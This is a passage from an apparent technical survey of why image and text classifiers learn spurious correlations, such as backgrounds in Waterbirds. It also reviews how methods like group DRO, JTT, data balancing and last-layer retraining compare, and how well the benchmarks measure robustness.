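- The classifier adds the two features with weights, w_bird · x_bird + w_back · x_back, and answers "waterbird" if the sum is positive.
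- Training starts with both weights at zero and reduces the average exponential loss, e to the power of −y times the sum, in very small steps.

At the start of training, every photograph has the same loss, so each has an equally large effect on the weights. All of them raise w_bird, while 95% raise w_back and 5% lower it. The classifier therefore starts by learning the background almost as fast as the bird, with w_back growing at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 times the speed of w_bird.

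What happens next depends on the margin, which is the sum multiplied by y and is positive when the answer is right. It equals w_bird + w_back for photographs with a matching background and w_bird − w_back for the others. After training for a time t (the number of steps multiplied by the step size), the two margins are

$$w_{\text{bird}} + w_{\text{back}} = \ln(1 + 1.9\,t) \qquad\qquad w_{\text{bird}} - w_{\text{back}} = \ln(1 + 0.1\,t)$$

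where 1.9 and 0.1 are twice the shares of matching and mismatched photographs. Adding and subtracting these gives the weights.

| Training time t | w_bird | w_back | w_back as a share of w_bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 62% |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 11% |

Both margins are positive from the first step, so accuracy on the training photographs is 100% in every group throughout. But suppose a new photograph shows a gull so far away that its feature has only half the usual strength. On a mismatched background, the margin is then 0.5 · w_bird − w_back. At t = 10 this is 0.92 − 1.15, which is negative, so the classifier gets the gull wrong, though it would get the same gull right on water. The last column shows how strong a bird's feature must be to outweigh the wrong background.

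The background weight stops growing at ½ · ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.47, while the bird's weight keeps growing. With unlimited training, the background weight would fall to zero relative to the bird's. But the bird's weight grows only with the logarithm of training time, because the loss and its gradient shrink as the predictions become more confident. With a step size of 0.001, a training time of 1,000 takes a million steps. If the background matched the bird only half the time, the background weight would stay at zero.

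Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew, and prove that the same slow correction occurs in a wider class of easy tasks and is slower when the correlation is stronger. To test this on neural networks, they made two copies of every image, one with a matching spurious feature and one with a mismatched feature. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new images, so only the counts differed. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set, both with handwritten digits and with small photographs that had a colored line added.

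Results from Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped image models fit this account. Worst-group accuracy was 6.7% after one pass through Waterbirds and 60.0% after 300, and on CelebA it rose from 25.0% to 41.1%. Class imbalance could also lower early worst-group accuracy, though, because a barely trained network may predict "landbird" or "not blond" too often regardless of the spurious attribute. On MultiNLI, further training made no real difference.

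### When exceptions are cheaper to fit

The linear example assumes that all birds are equally clear, and with unlimited training its shortcut disappears. With varied birds it may not.

Long training tends toward the linear classifier with the largest margin among those that fit the training data. This is the same as finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that when only the core features are used, these weights grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger set contains more unusual examples. Fitting all 4,795 birds by their appearance therefore takes larger weights than fitting only the 240 on mismatched backgrounds.

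That leaves a cheaper way to fit everything. A moderate weight on the background takes care of most birds, and the bird features have to do the hard work only for the exceptions. Let ρ be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. For a spurious feature with values of +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues show that its weight is, roughly,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \;\leq\; w_{\text{back}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

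When ρ is near 1, the upper limit forces the background's weight close to zero. When ρ is below 1/16, the lower limit on that weight exceeds one half, so switching the background changes the margin by more than 1. That is enough to reverse the answer for examples that only just had the required margin. The paper calls this a geometric skew and describes the limits as instructive rather than tight. For the easy tasks and linear classifiers it studies, a spurious feature does no harm when both skews are absent. It says real tasks are likely to have other causes of failure as well.

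Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument about memorization in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. An overparameterized model has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data perfectly. It can use accidental details of a photograph, such as the exact pattern of some leaves, to correct its answer for that photograph without changing its answers for others. When the model has very many inputs, these details are nearly unrelated between photographs, so each correction adds separately to the squared size of the weights.

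As a made-up example, take 1,000 photographs, 50 of them with mismatched backgrounds, and suppose that some birds are too blurred to recognize:

| Main rule | Training photographs to memorize | Accuracy on new photographs, average | Accuracy on new photographs, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the background | 50 (every mismatched one) | 95% | 0% |
| Go by the bird, wrong for 10% in each group | 100 | 90% | 90% |

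A model can reach 100% accuracy on the training set with either rule by memorizing the exceptions. Training that favors small weights will produce a model that uses the background, because that rule has half as many exceptions. If 200 of the photographs had mismatched backgrounds, the bird rule would require less memorization.

Sagawa and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a linear model. If the model uses only the spurious feature, the squared size of its weights grows with the number of minority examples. If it uses only the core feature, and that feature is noisy, the squared size grows with the number of all examples. They show that a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of some group, whereas a small one can keep its error below a quarter in every group. The theorem assumes extreme conditions. The majority must make up at least 99.95% of the data, compared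 with 95% in Waterbirds, and there must be at least 100 minority examples, so the training set must contain more than 200,000 examples.

Their experiments used milder conditions. The training loss gave each group equal total weight, so a model had to fit the rare groups to reach a low loss. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test accuracy of 74.4%. As the network was widened, training accuracy rose to 100% and worst-group test accuracy fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, where the classifiers were built on a fixed pretrained network, worst-group test accuracy was 73.4% for the best small model and 57.6% for the best large one. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets. With ordinary, unweighted training, worst-group accuracy was low at every size.

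To find out what caused the fall, they repeated the experiment on 3,000 artificial examples whose spurious features were much clearer than the core ones. Larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when they replaced the spurious features with noise, or when they made the majority and minority groups the same size. Both results follow from the argument that models learn the shortcut because it reduces how much they must memorize, since in each case it no longer does.

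The argument also explains why giving minority examples more weight does little for a very large linear model. If the model can fit every training example, changing the weights doesn't change which classifier has the largest margin. Discarding majority examples does change it, because a model that uses the core rule then has fewer exceptions to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the CelebA training photographs, with the same number from each group, and a large network trained on them reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group.

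LaBonte and colleagues found that larger models can do better on the worst group if training balances the classes suitably, and worse if it doesn't. They also report that their MultiNLI models didn't fit the training data perfectly at any size, so the argument about perfect fits may not apply to many language models trained in the usual way.

The results with the strong penalty show the same preference for small weights in a simpler form. On Waterbirds, the penalty kept the network from memorizing the exceptions, so it misclassified most of its worst group, waterbirds on land, even in training. Because that group makes up 1.2% of the photographs, these errors raise the average loss very little.

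### Theory from 2025 and 2026

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes what happens during training when the core feature is harder to learn than the spurious one. It studies a small two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples. The correct label depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. A third input, the spurious feature, is correlated with the label by itself. The paper shows that the spurious feature competes with the core one and eventually suppresses it, whereas in the linear example above, the core feature (the bird) always dominates in the end.

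*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns the spurious feature faster early in training, under two assumptions. The data follow a statistical model that cleanly separates the two features, and the network is so wide that its internal features hardly change during training. The second assumption makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out much of what real networks do, since they also learn new features. Like the linear example, the theorem covers which feature the network learns first, not what it has learned after long training.

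The training algorithm also affects how much a network relies on spurious features. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each parameter. The data were artificial strings of yes-or-no values in which a complex core feature always predicted the label and a simpler spurious one was only correlated with it. Networks trained with Adam were more accurate on the test data, learned more of the core feature and retained less of the spurious one. Shah and colleagues had found an extreme preference for simple features with several training algorithms, so the size of Adam's advantage probably depends on the data.

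*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that interfering with a small share of a trained network's neurons substantially lowered accuracy on the minority groups but hardly changed it on the majority groups. The researchers conclude that these neurons memorize minority examples, which would explain high training accuracy and poor test accuracy on those groups.

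The experiment fits the memorization account, but the same pattern could arise without memorization. A network that loses some of its ability to recognize birds can still classify a waterbird on water correctly from the background, but for a waterbird on land it has to rely on the bird itself. Damaging neurons that recognize birds in general would therefore also lower accuracy mainly on the minority groups. Comparing the loss of accuracy on training photographs with the loss on new ones would help separate the two explanations, because neurons that only memorize should matter for the training photographs and hardly at all for new ones.

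## What comparisons of training methods have shown

Comparisons of training methods provide evidence about why networks learn shortcuts as well as about which remedies work, because different explanations lead to different predictions. If rare groups fail because they add little to the average loss, giving them more weight should help. If the network memorizes the exceptions, extra weight should do little until something prevents the memorizing. If the network can already recognize the bird but gives it too little weight in its last layer, retraining that layer alone should be enough.

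### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

In symbols, group DRO minimizes the highest group loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

An earlier algorithm trained only on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. They instead give each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeat three steps:

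1. Pick a group g and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by a factor that grows with the example's loss, then rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \, e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta; (x, y))}$$

3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on this example, in proportion to the group's weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \, \nabla \ell(\theta; (x, y))$$

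The step sizes η_q and η_θ control how fast the group weights and the model parameters change, respectively. With η_q = 0.1, if one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's over 20 updates to each group's weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4. In practice, the algorithm uses small batches of examples, and training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM.

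The table shows group DRO's results under the same settings that Sagawa and colleagues used for ERM, and the difference from ERM in percentage points.

| Dataset | Training | Worst group | Difference from ERM | Average | Difference from ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 76.9% | +16.9 | 97.4% | +0.1 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 84.6% | +63.3 | 96.6% | +0.9 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 86.0% | +79.3 | 93.2% | −0.6 |
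| CelebA | Ordinary | 41.1% | 0.0 | 94.7% | −0.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 86.7% | +48.9 | 93.5% | −2.3 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 88.3% | +63.3 | 91.8% | −2.8 |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 66.4% | +0.7 | 82.0% | −0.5 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 77.7% | +11.7 | 81.4% | −1.4 |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO helped only when something kept the model from fitting its training data perfectly. Once a model has almost no loss on any training example, the worst group's loss is also close to zero, so giving that group more weight has little effect. Waterbirds is a partial exception, because group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points there even though the network fitted every training image. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe group DRO and standard training as performing similarly without stronger regularization, such as a larger L2 penalty or early stopping.

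The largest differences in the table exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, because early stopping and strong penalties make ERM much worse on the image datasets. When the researchers tuned each method separately, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, respectively.

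Part of the improvement on Waterbirds came from a correction for group size. A network fits a small group's training examples more closely than its test examples, so the group's training loss understates its test loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a tuned constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With the strong penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

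### Balancing the data

A simpler remedy is to change how often the model sees each group. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws from each group equally often.

Group subsampling leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 56 from each group. Reweighting keeps all the images but repeats the rare ones. In one pass of 4,795 draws, about 1,200 come from the 56 images of waterbirds on land, so each of those images is used about 21 times.

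Both methods require a group label for every training example. Without group labels, researchers can still balance the classes. In Waterbirds, class subsampling cuts the landbirds from about 3,680 to about 1,110 to match the number of waterbirds. But about 95% of each kind of bird still has the matching background, so the spurious correlation remains.

### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed JTT, a method that tries to find the minority examples without group labels for the training data. It relies on the observation that when a network has not fitted its training data perfectly, its errors tend to be on the minority groups.

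First, JTT trains a network with ERM for a limited number of passes and collects the training examples that it misclassifies into an error set E. It then trains a second network in which those examples count λ times as much:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped ERM network shows why this could work. Its worst-group training accuracy of 7.1% corresponds to 4 correct predictions on the 56 waterbirds on land. The other 52 would enter the error set, and with λ = 50 they would count as 2,600 examples. If the first network trains for too long, it fits every training example and the error set is empty. Mislabeled and unusually difficult examples also enter the error set, whatever their background.

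Liu and colleagues report that JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

### Comparing the methods with equal tuning

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods again, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and repeating each combination five times. They used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose the settings and stopping time for every method, including ERM. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

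| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Reweighted classes | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Subsampled classes | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Reweighted groups | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
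| Subsampled groups | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The most surprising scores in the table are ERM's, which are 32 points higher on CelebA and 22 points higher on Waterbirds than the best Sagawa and colleagues obtained with it. A wider search over settings therefore accounted for much of the improvement that researchers had credited to new methods. By these figures, JTT closed only about 9% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. This may slightly understate JTT's performance, because JTT has six settings to tune and ERM has four, so 50 random combinations cover its possibilities less thoroughly.

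Group DRO has the highest mean only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling groups averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where only about 7% of the training hypotheses contain one of the negation words. Balancing the six groups raises that share to 50%, and subsampling also discards more than 95% of the data. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier found that reweighting groups on MultiNLI gave lower worst-group accuracy than ERM, apparently because it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

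When Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularized models, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting groups and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling groups. This agrees with the theoretical argument about very large linear models. A pass through the data took 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO.

### When balancing stops helping

Reweighting can improve a network early in training and then lose its effect. Idrissi and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy peak early and then decline for both kinds of reweighting and for group DRO. Subsampling groups gave more stable results. At NeurIPS 2024, LaBonte and colleagues reported the same problem for class balancing. When they repeated examples from the rare class or gave them more weight, worst-group accuracy could fall as training continued, until it was no better than without balancing. Larger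 pretrained models didn't prevent this.

Repetition is a likely cause. A network trained for 300 passes, with 21 views per pass, is shown each photograph of a waterbird on land more than 6,000 times and could memorize it. Subsampling avoids unequal repetition but discards information, and it can remove rare examples if researchers balance only the classes. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this is why class subsampling scored only 51.2% on CivilComments.

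*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the choice of balancing method greatly changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA but barely changed average accuracy, which stayed high.

### Retraining only the last layer

The earlier layers of a network turn an image x into a list of numbers z, called features. The last layer multiplies these by weights and adds them up to get a score for each class. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed, changes only those final weights:

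1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and compute the features z for a set of held-out examples with equal numbers from each group.
3. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a network's earlier layers keep information about the bird, since no choice of final-layer weights could recover it if they discarded it. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on images of the birds against plain gray.

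| Training images | Worst group, birds on backgrounds | Worst group, birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained with a perfect correlation had no images of waterbirds on land in its training data. When the background was removed, it still recognized birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced data. It had learned features of the bird, but the background had more weight in its predictions. DFR's success on Waterbirds implies the same thing.

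The last row shows that the background can also interfere when it isn't correlated with the label in training. A network trained on gray backgrounds could not learn that water goes with waterbirds, but its accuracy fell by 20 points when the birds appeared in front of scenery.

Because pretraining may have helped these networks, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images like Shah and colleagues', with a simple digit above a more complex picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the images, they could still recover the core feature from the final features with high accuracy. When the digit always matched the label, they could recover the core feature if the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, even though the original network scored 0% on its worst group. Recovery worked much less well for cars and trucks. Shah and colleagues'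 result therefore shows that the original networks did not use the complex feature, but it does not show that they always failed to learn it.

DFR works better in some settings than in others. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that a network can discard important attributes before its last layer. They selected features from all the layers and obtained significant improvements on several benchmarks. On MultiNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava found that retraining only BERT's last layer lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. The same procedure hardly changed RoBERTa's score (70.9%, compared with 71.3% for ERM). The worst group had only 87 test pairs, but the small sample doesn't explain a loss of 24 points. BERT's final features apparently don't contain the answer for this task in a form that a new last layer can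 easily use.

### SubpopBench: which problems the methods solve

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, covers spurious correlations, class imbalance and two other problems:

- Attribute imbalance: one attribute value is much rarer than another, such as few photographs taken at night.
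- Attribute generalization: the test data contain attribute values that are absent from training, such as a new background.

A dataset can have several of these problems, so the researchers classified each dataset by its dominant one. Existing methods generally did better than ERM on spurious correlations and class imbalance, but hardly any better on attribute imbalance, and worse on attribute generalization.

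To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the data separately for the earlier layers and for the last layer. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| Dominant problem | Balanced data for the earlier layers | Balanced data for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
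| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The first row supports Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation on a wider range of data. The second row suggests that an underrepresented attribute is a different problem, which requires better features.

When no group labels were available, methods that need groups used the classes instead. DFR had the highest mean worst-group accuracy in this setting, at 66.2% compared with 59.9% for ERM. Waterbirds, CelebA and two collections of chest X-rays account for the entire gain. DFR's average over the other eight datasets was slightly below ERM's, and on MultiNLI it scored 63.8%, compared with ERM's 66.4%.

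Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of examples given a label that really have it. Suppose a method raises a classifier's accuracy on CelebA's 1,387 blond men from 41% to 89%, but lowers it on the 66,874 other men from 99.5% to 95%. Worst-group accuracy more than doubles, but the share of men labeled "blond" who are blond falls from 63% to 27%. A medical test changed in a similar way would find more of the patients it used to miss, but would send many more healthy people for further examination.

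### SpuCo: slower cues and more groups

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), Joshi, Xue and colleagues trained over 5,000 models on five image datasets, including two new ones. In one of these datasets, SpuCoSun, models classify the type of scene, such as recreational or residential, and the images include a generated object that correlates with it. Recreational scenes mostly contain a golf ball in the version with a fast cue, and a basketball, golf ball or tennis ball in the version with a slow cue, which takes a network longer to learn.

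| Method | Worst group, fast cue | Worst group, slow cue |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| Balanced groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |

The slow cue harmed ERM less but JTT more. When a network learns the object slowly, it also uses the scene early in training, so its errors no longer identify the minority examples well. Joshi and colleagues confirmed that methods like JTT wrongly assigned more minority examples to the majority when the cue was slow. Balancing with known groups does not depend on the network's errors.

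The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also grew with the number of groups. Averaged over the methods, it was at most about 5 points on datasets with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets differ in other ways. Random measurement error also lowers worst-group accuracy more when there are more groups. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, so if true accuracy were 75% in every group, the lowest of the 16 measured accuracies would average about 5 points below that, which would explain less than a third of the 18-point gap.

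In Joshi and colleagues' results, balancing groups did better than group DRO on four of the five datasets. Group DRO was slightly ahead on CelebA, at 89.4% to 88.6%, although they write that balancing did better on every dataset.

Tuning again made a large difference. Within the recommended ranges, the worst settings reached at most 30% of the best settings' worst-group accuracy. On UrbanCars, where Li and colleagues had found that reducing one shortcut increased another, careful tuning improved the methods' worst-group accuracy by 23% on average. Some of the difficulty with multiple shortcuts therefore came from choosing settings.

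### Group labels used for choosing settings

JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 19.7 for JTT, 10.4 for subsampled groups and 14.9 for group DRO. Each of these drops is larger than the 7-point difference between ERM and group DRO when both are chosen using group labels, so in these experiments the labels helped more in choosing a model than in training it.

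Methods described as using "validation labels only" can also have more information about the minority group than that description suggests. The balanced validation set of Waterbirds contains 133 images of waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the much larger training set. DFR can train its last layer on these validation images, so it may train on more examples of the smallest group than group DRO does. *ProME* (2026) therefore puts methods that fit part of a model to validation groups in a separate category.

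Yang and colleagues propose choosing models by worst-class accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy on any single label. This requires no group labels. On six datasets, they compared several selection criteria with an ideal choice based on the true worst-group accuracy. Choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 1.8 points on average, and choosing by overall accuracy lost 15.0.

Worst-class accuracy probably works as a criterion because a minority group makes up a larger share of its own class than of the whole dataset. Blond men are 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training set but 0.9% of everyone in it, so a 48-point improvement on them raises accuracy on the blond class by 2.7 points and overall accuracy by 0.4. Worst-class accuracy also falls when a model does poorly on the rarer class as a whole. The criterion lost 5.0 points even on CelebA, and it may be less helpful on MultiNLI, which is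 not among the six datasets and whose classes are equal in size.

For methods that infer groups, Joshi and colleagues suggest checking the inferred groups directly against a labeled validation set. This still requires labels, but it avoids training a second network for every combination of settings. They estimate that the search for good settings would then take about one-hundredth of the computation.

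### Scores reported in 2026

Recent papers often report which labels each method used. The table gives worst-group accuracies from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026). It shows the accuracies that new methods need to exceed, but does not rank every method published in 2025 and 2026.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Reported in |
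|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Validation, to retrain the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% | *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* |
| JTT | Validation, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* |
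| Correction of a trained network without retraining | None | 63.8% | 53.8% | *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* |
| ERM | None | 45.9% | 43.4% | *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* |

Sagawa and colleagues published the group DRO scores of 91.4% and 88.9% in 2019, and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists the same figures. The last two rows are less comparable with the others on Waterbirds because they come from a smaller network. The ERM scores are far below the 85.5% and 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues reached with careful tuning.

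In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 comparison, the best method on MultiNLI scored 73.9% with BERT and 77.0% with RoBERTa. This method comes from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) and constrains the network's internal features during training. Idrissi and colleagues scored 78.0% with group DRO and BERT in 2021, but on a different test set.

Training methods that target spurious correlations may have little left to gain on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues' network scored 91.9% on its worst group after standard training on data with no correlation between bird and background. The best methods in the table reach about the same accuracy, so most of their remaining errors probably have causes other than that correlation, such as birds that are hard to identify. But when *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning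 with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group, worst-group accuracy fell noticeably for most of the existing methods it tested.

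## Whether the benchmarks measure reliance on spurious cues

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared worst-group accuracies across datasets, using the results that Yang and colleagues published for SubpopBench. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, was the best training method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Across all the methods, scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and even scores on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. The published results for WILDS showed similar disagreement.

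The methods averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so both datasets left room for methods to differ. The saturation that Lynch and colleagues had complained about in older benchmarks therefore doesn't explain the disagreement.

Measurement error may explain part of it. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, their worst-group scores on NICO++ included 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which match 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45. They averaged three runs per method, so the worst group probably has only 15 test pictures. One picture would then change a run's score by 6.7 points, more than the standard deviation of the published methods' scores. The best-scoring method on Waterbirds also changed in the new runs, from DFR to LISA, which trains on blends of two images.

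The two datasets also pose different problems. Zhang and colleagues built NICO++ to test performance in unfamiliar contexts, so a method can do badly on it for reasons other than a correlation between context and label.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for any benchmark that compares remedies for spurious correlations:

- ERM failure: standard training must do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
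- Discriminative power: different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks about which methods are good, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task, which they estimate from two models. One is trained with ERM, and the other gives each training example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. They then compute

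$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

where X_worst and Y_worst are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group, and each P is the probability that the model M assigns to those labels. K is positive when reweighting helps the worst group and near zero when it makes no difference. The published values are presumably averages per example, since the log ratio for a whole group of images would be far larger. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, Waterbirds' K of 1.32 means that the reweighted network typically gives the correct label 3.7 times the probability that the ERM network does.

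Researchers often measure a spurious correlation by the mutual information between the attribute and the label. This depends only on how often the two occur together, not on how easily a model can detect the attribute or learn the core feature. For example, a network that sees only grayscale images can't use the colors in Colored MNIST, however well they predict the label.

Bell and colleagues built two datasets that show the difference. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants contains photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the spurious attribute. Both have the same group sizes as Waterbirds, so the mutual information between the spurious attribute and the label is also the same, about 0.54 of the 0.78 bits needed to know the label.

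| Dataset | Spurious attribute | Mutual information | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water or land | 0.54 bits | 1.32 |
| Citybirds | City or countryside | 0.54 bits | 1.32 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Asia or Europe | 0.54 bits | 0.22 |

A simple classifier using a pretrained network's features did no better than chance at telling the continents apart, so a network could make little use of the correlation with continent. Covering the Waterbirds backgrounds with visual noise lowered K, and covering the birds raised it, though neither edit changes the mutual information.

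### Which benchmarks passed

The table gives results for ten datasets. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, grouped here by the patient's race and gender. The last column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference in K grows, so a higher number is better.

| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
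| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
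| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-9 meets none of the requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only on convergent validity. They set no numerical cutoffs. On discriminative power, for example, MetaShift passes with 2.95 points and ImageNet-9 fails with only slightly less, 2.16.

The convergent validity scores also depend on how K is defined. K measures how much reweighting helps, and several of the 22 methods are forms of reweighting, so those methods should do well together on benchmarks with a high K. Waterbirds and Citybirds probably have high scores partly because they are similar to each other, with the same kinds of bird and the same K.

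### What a low K means

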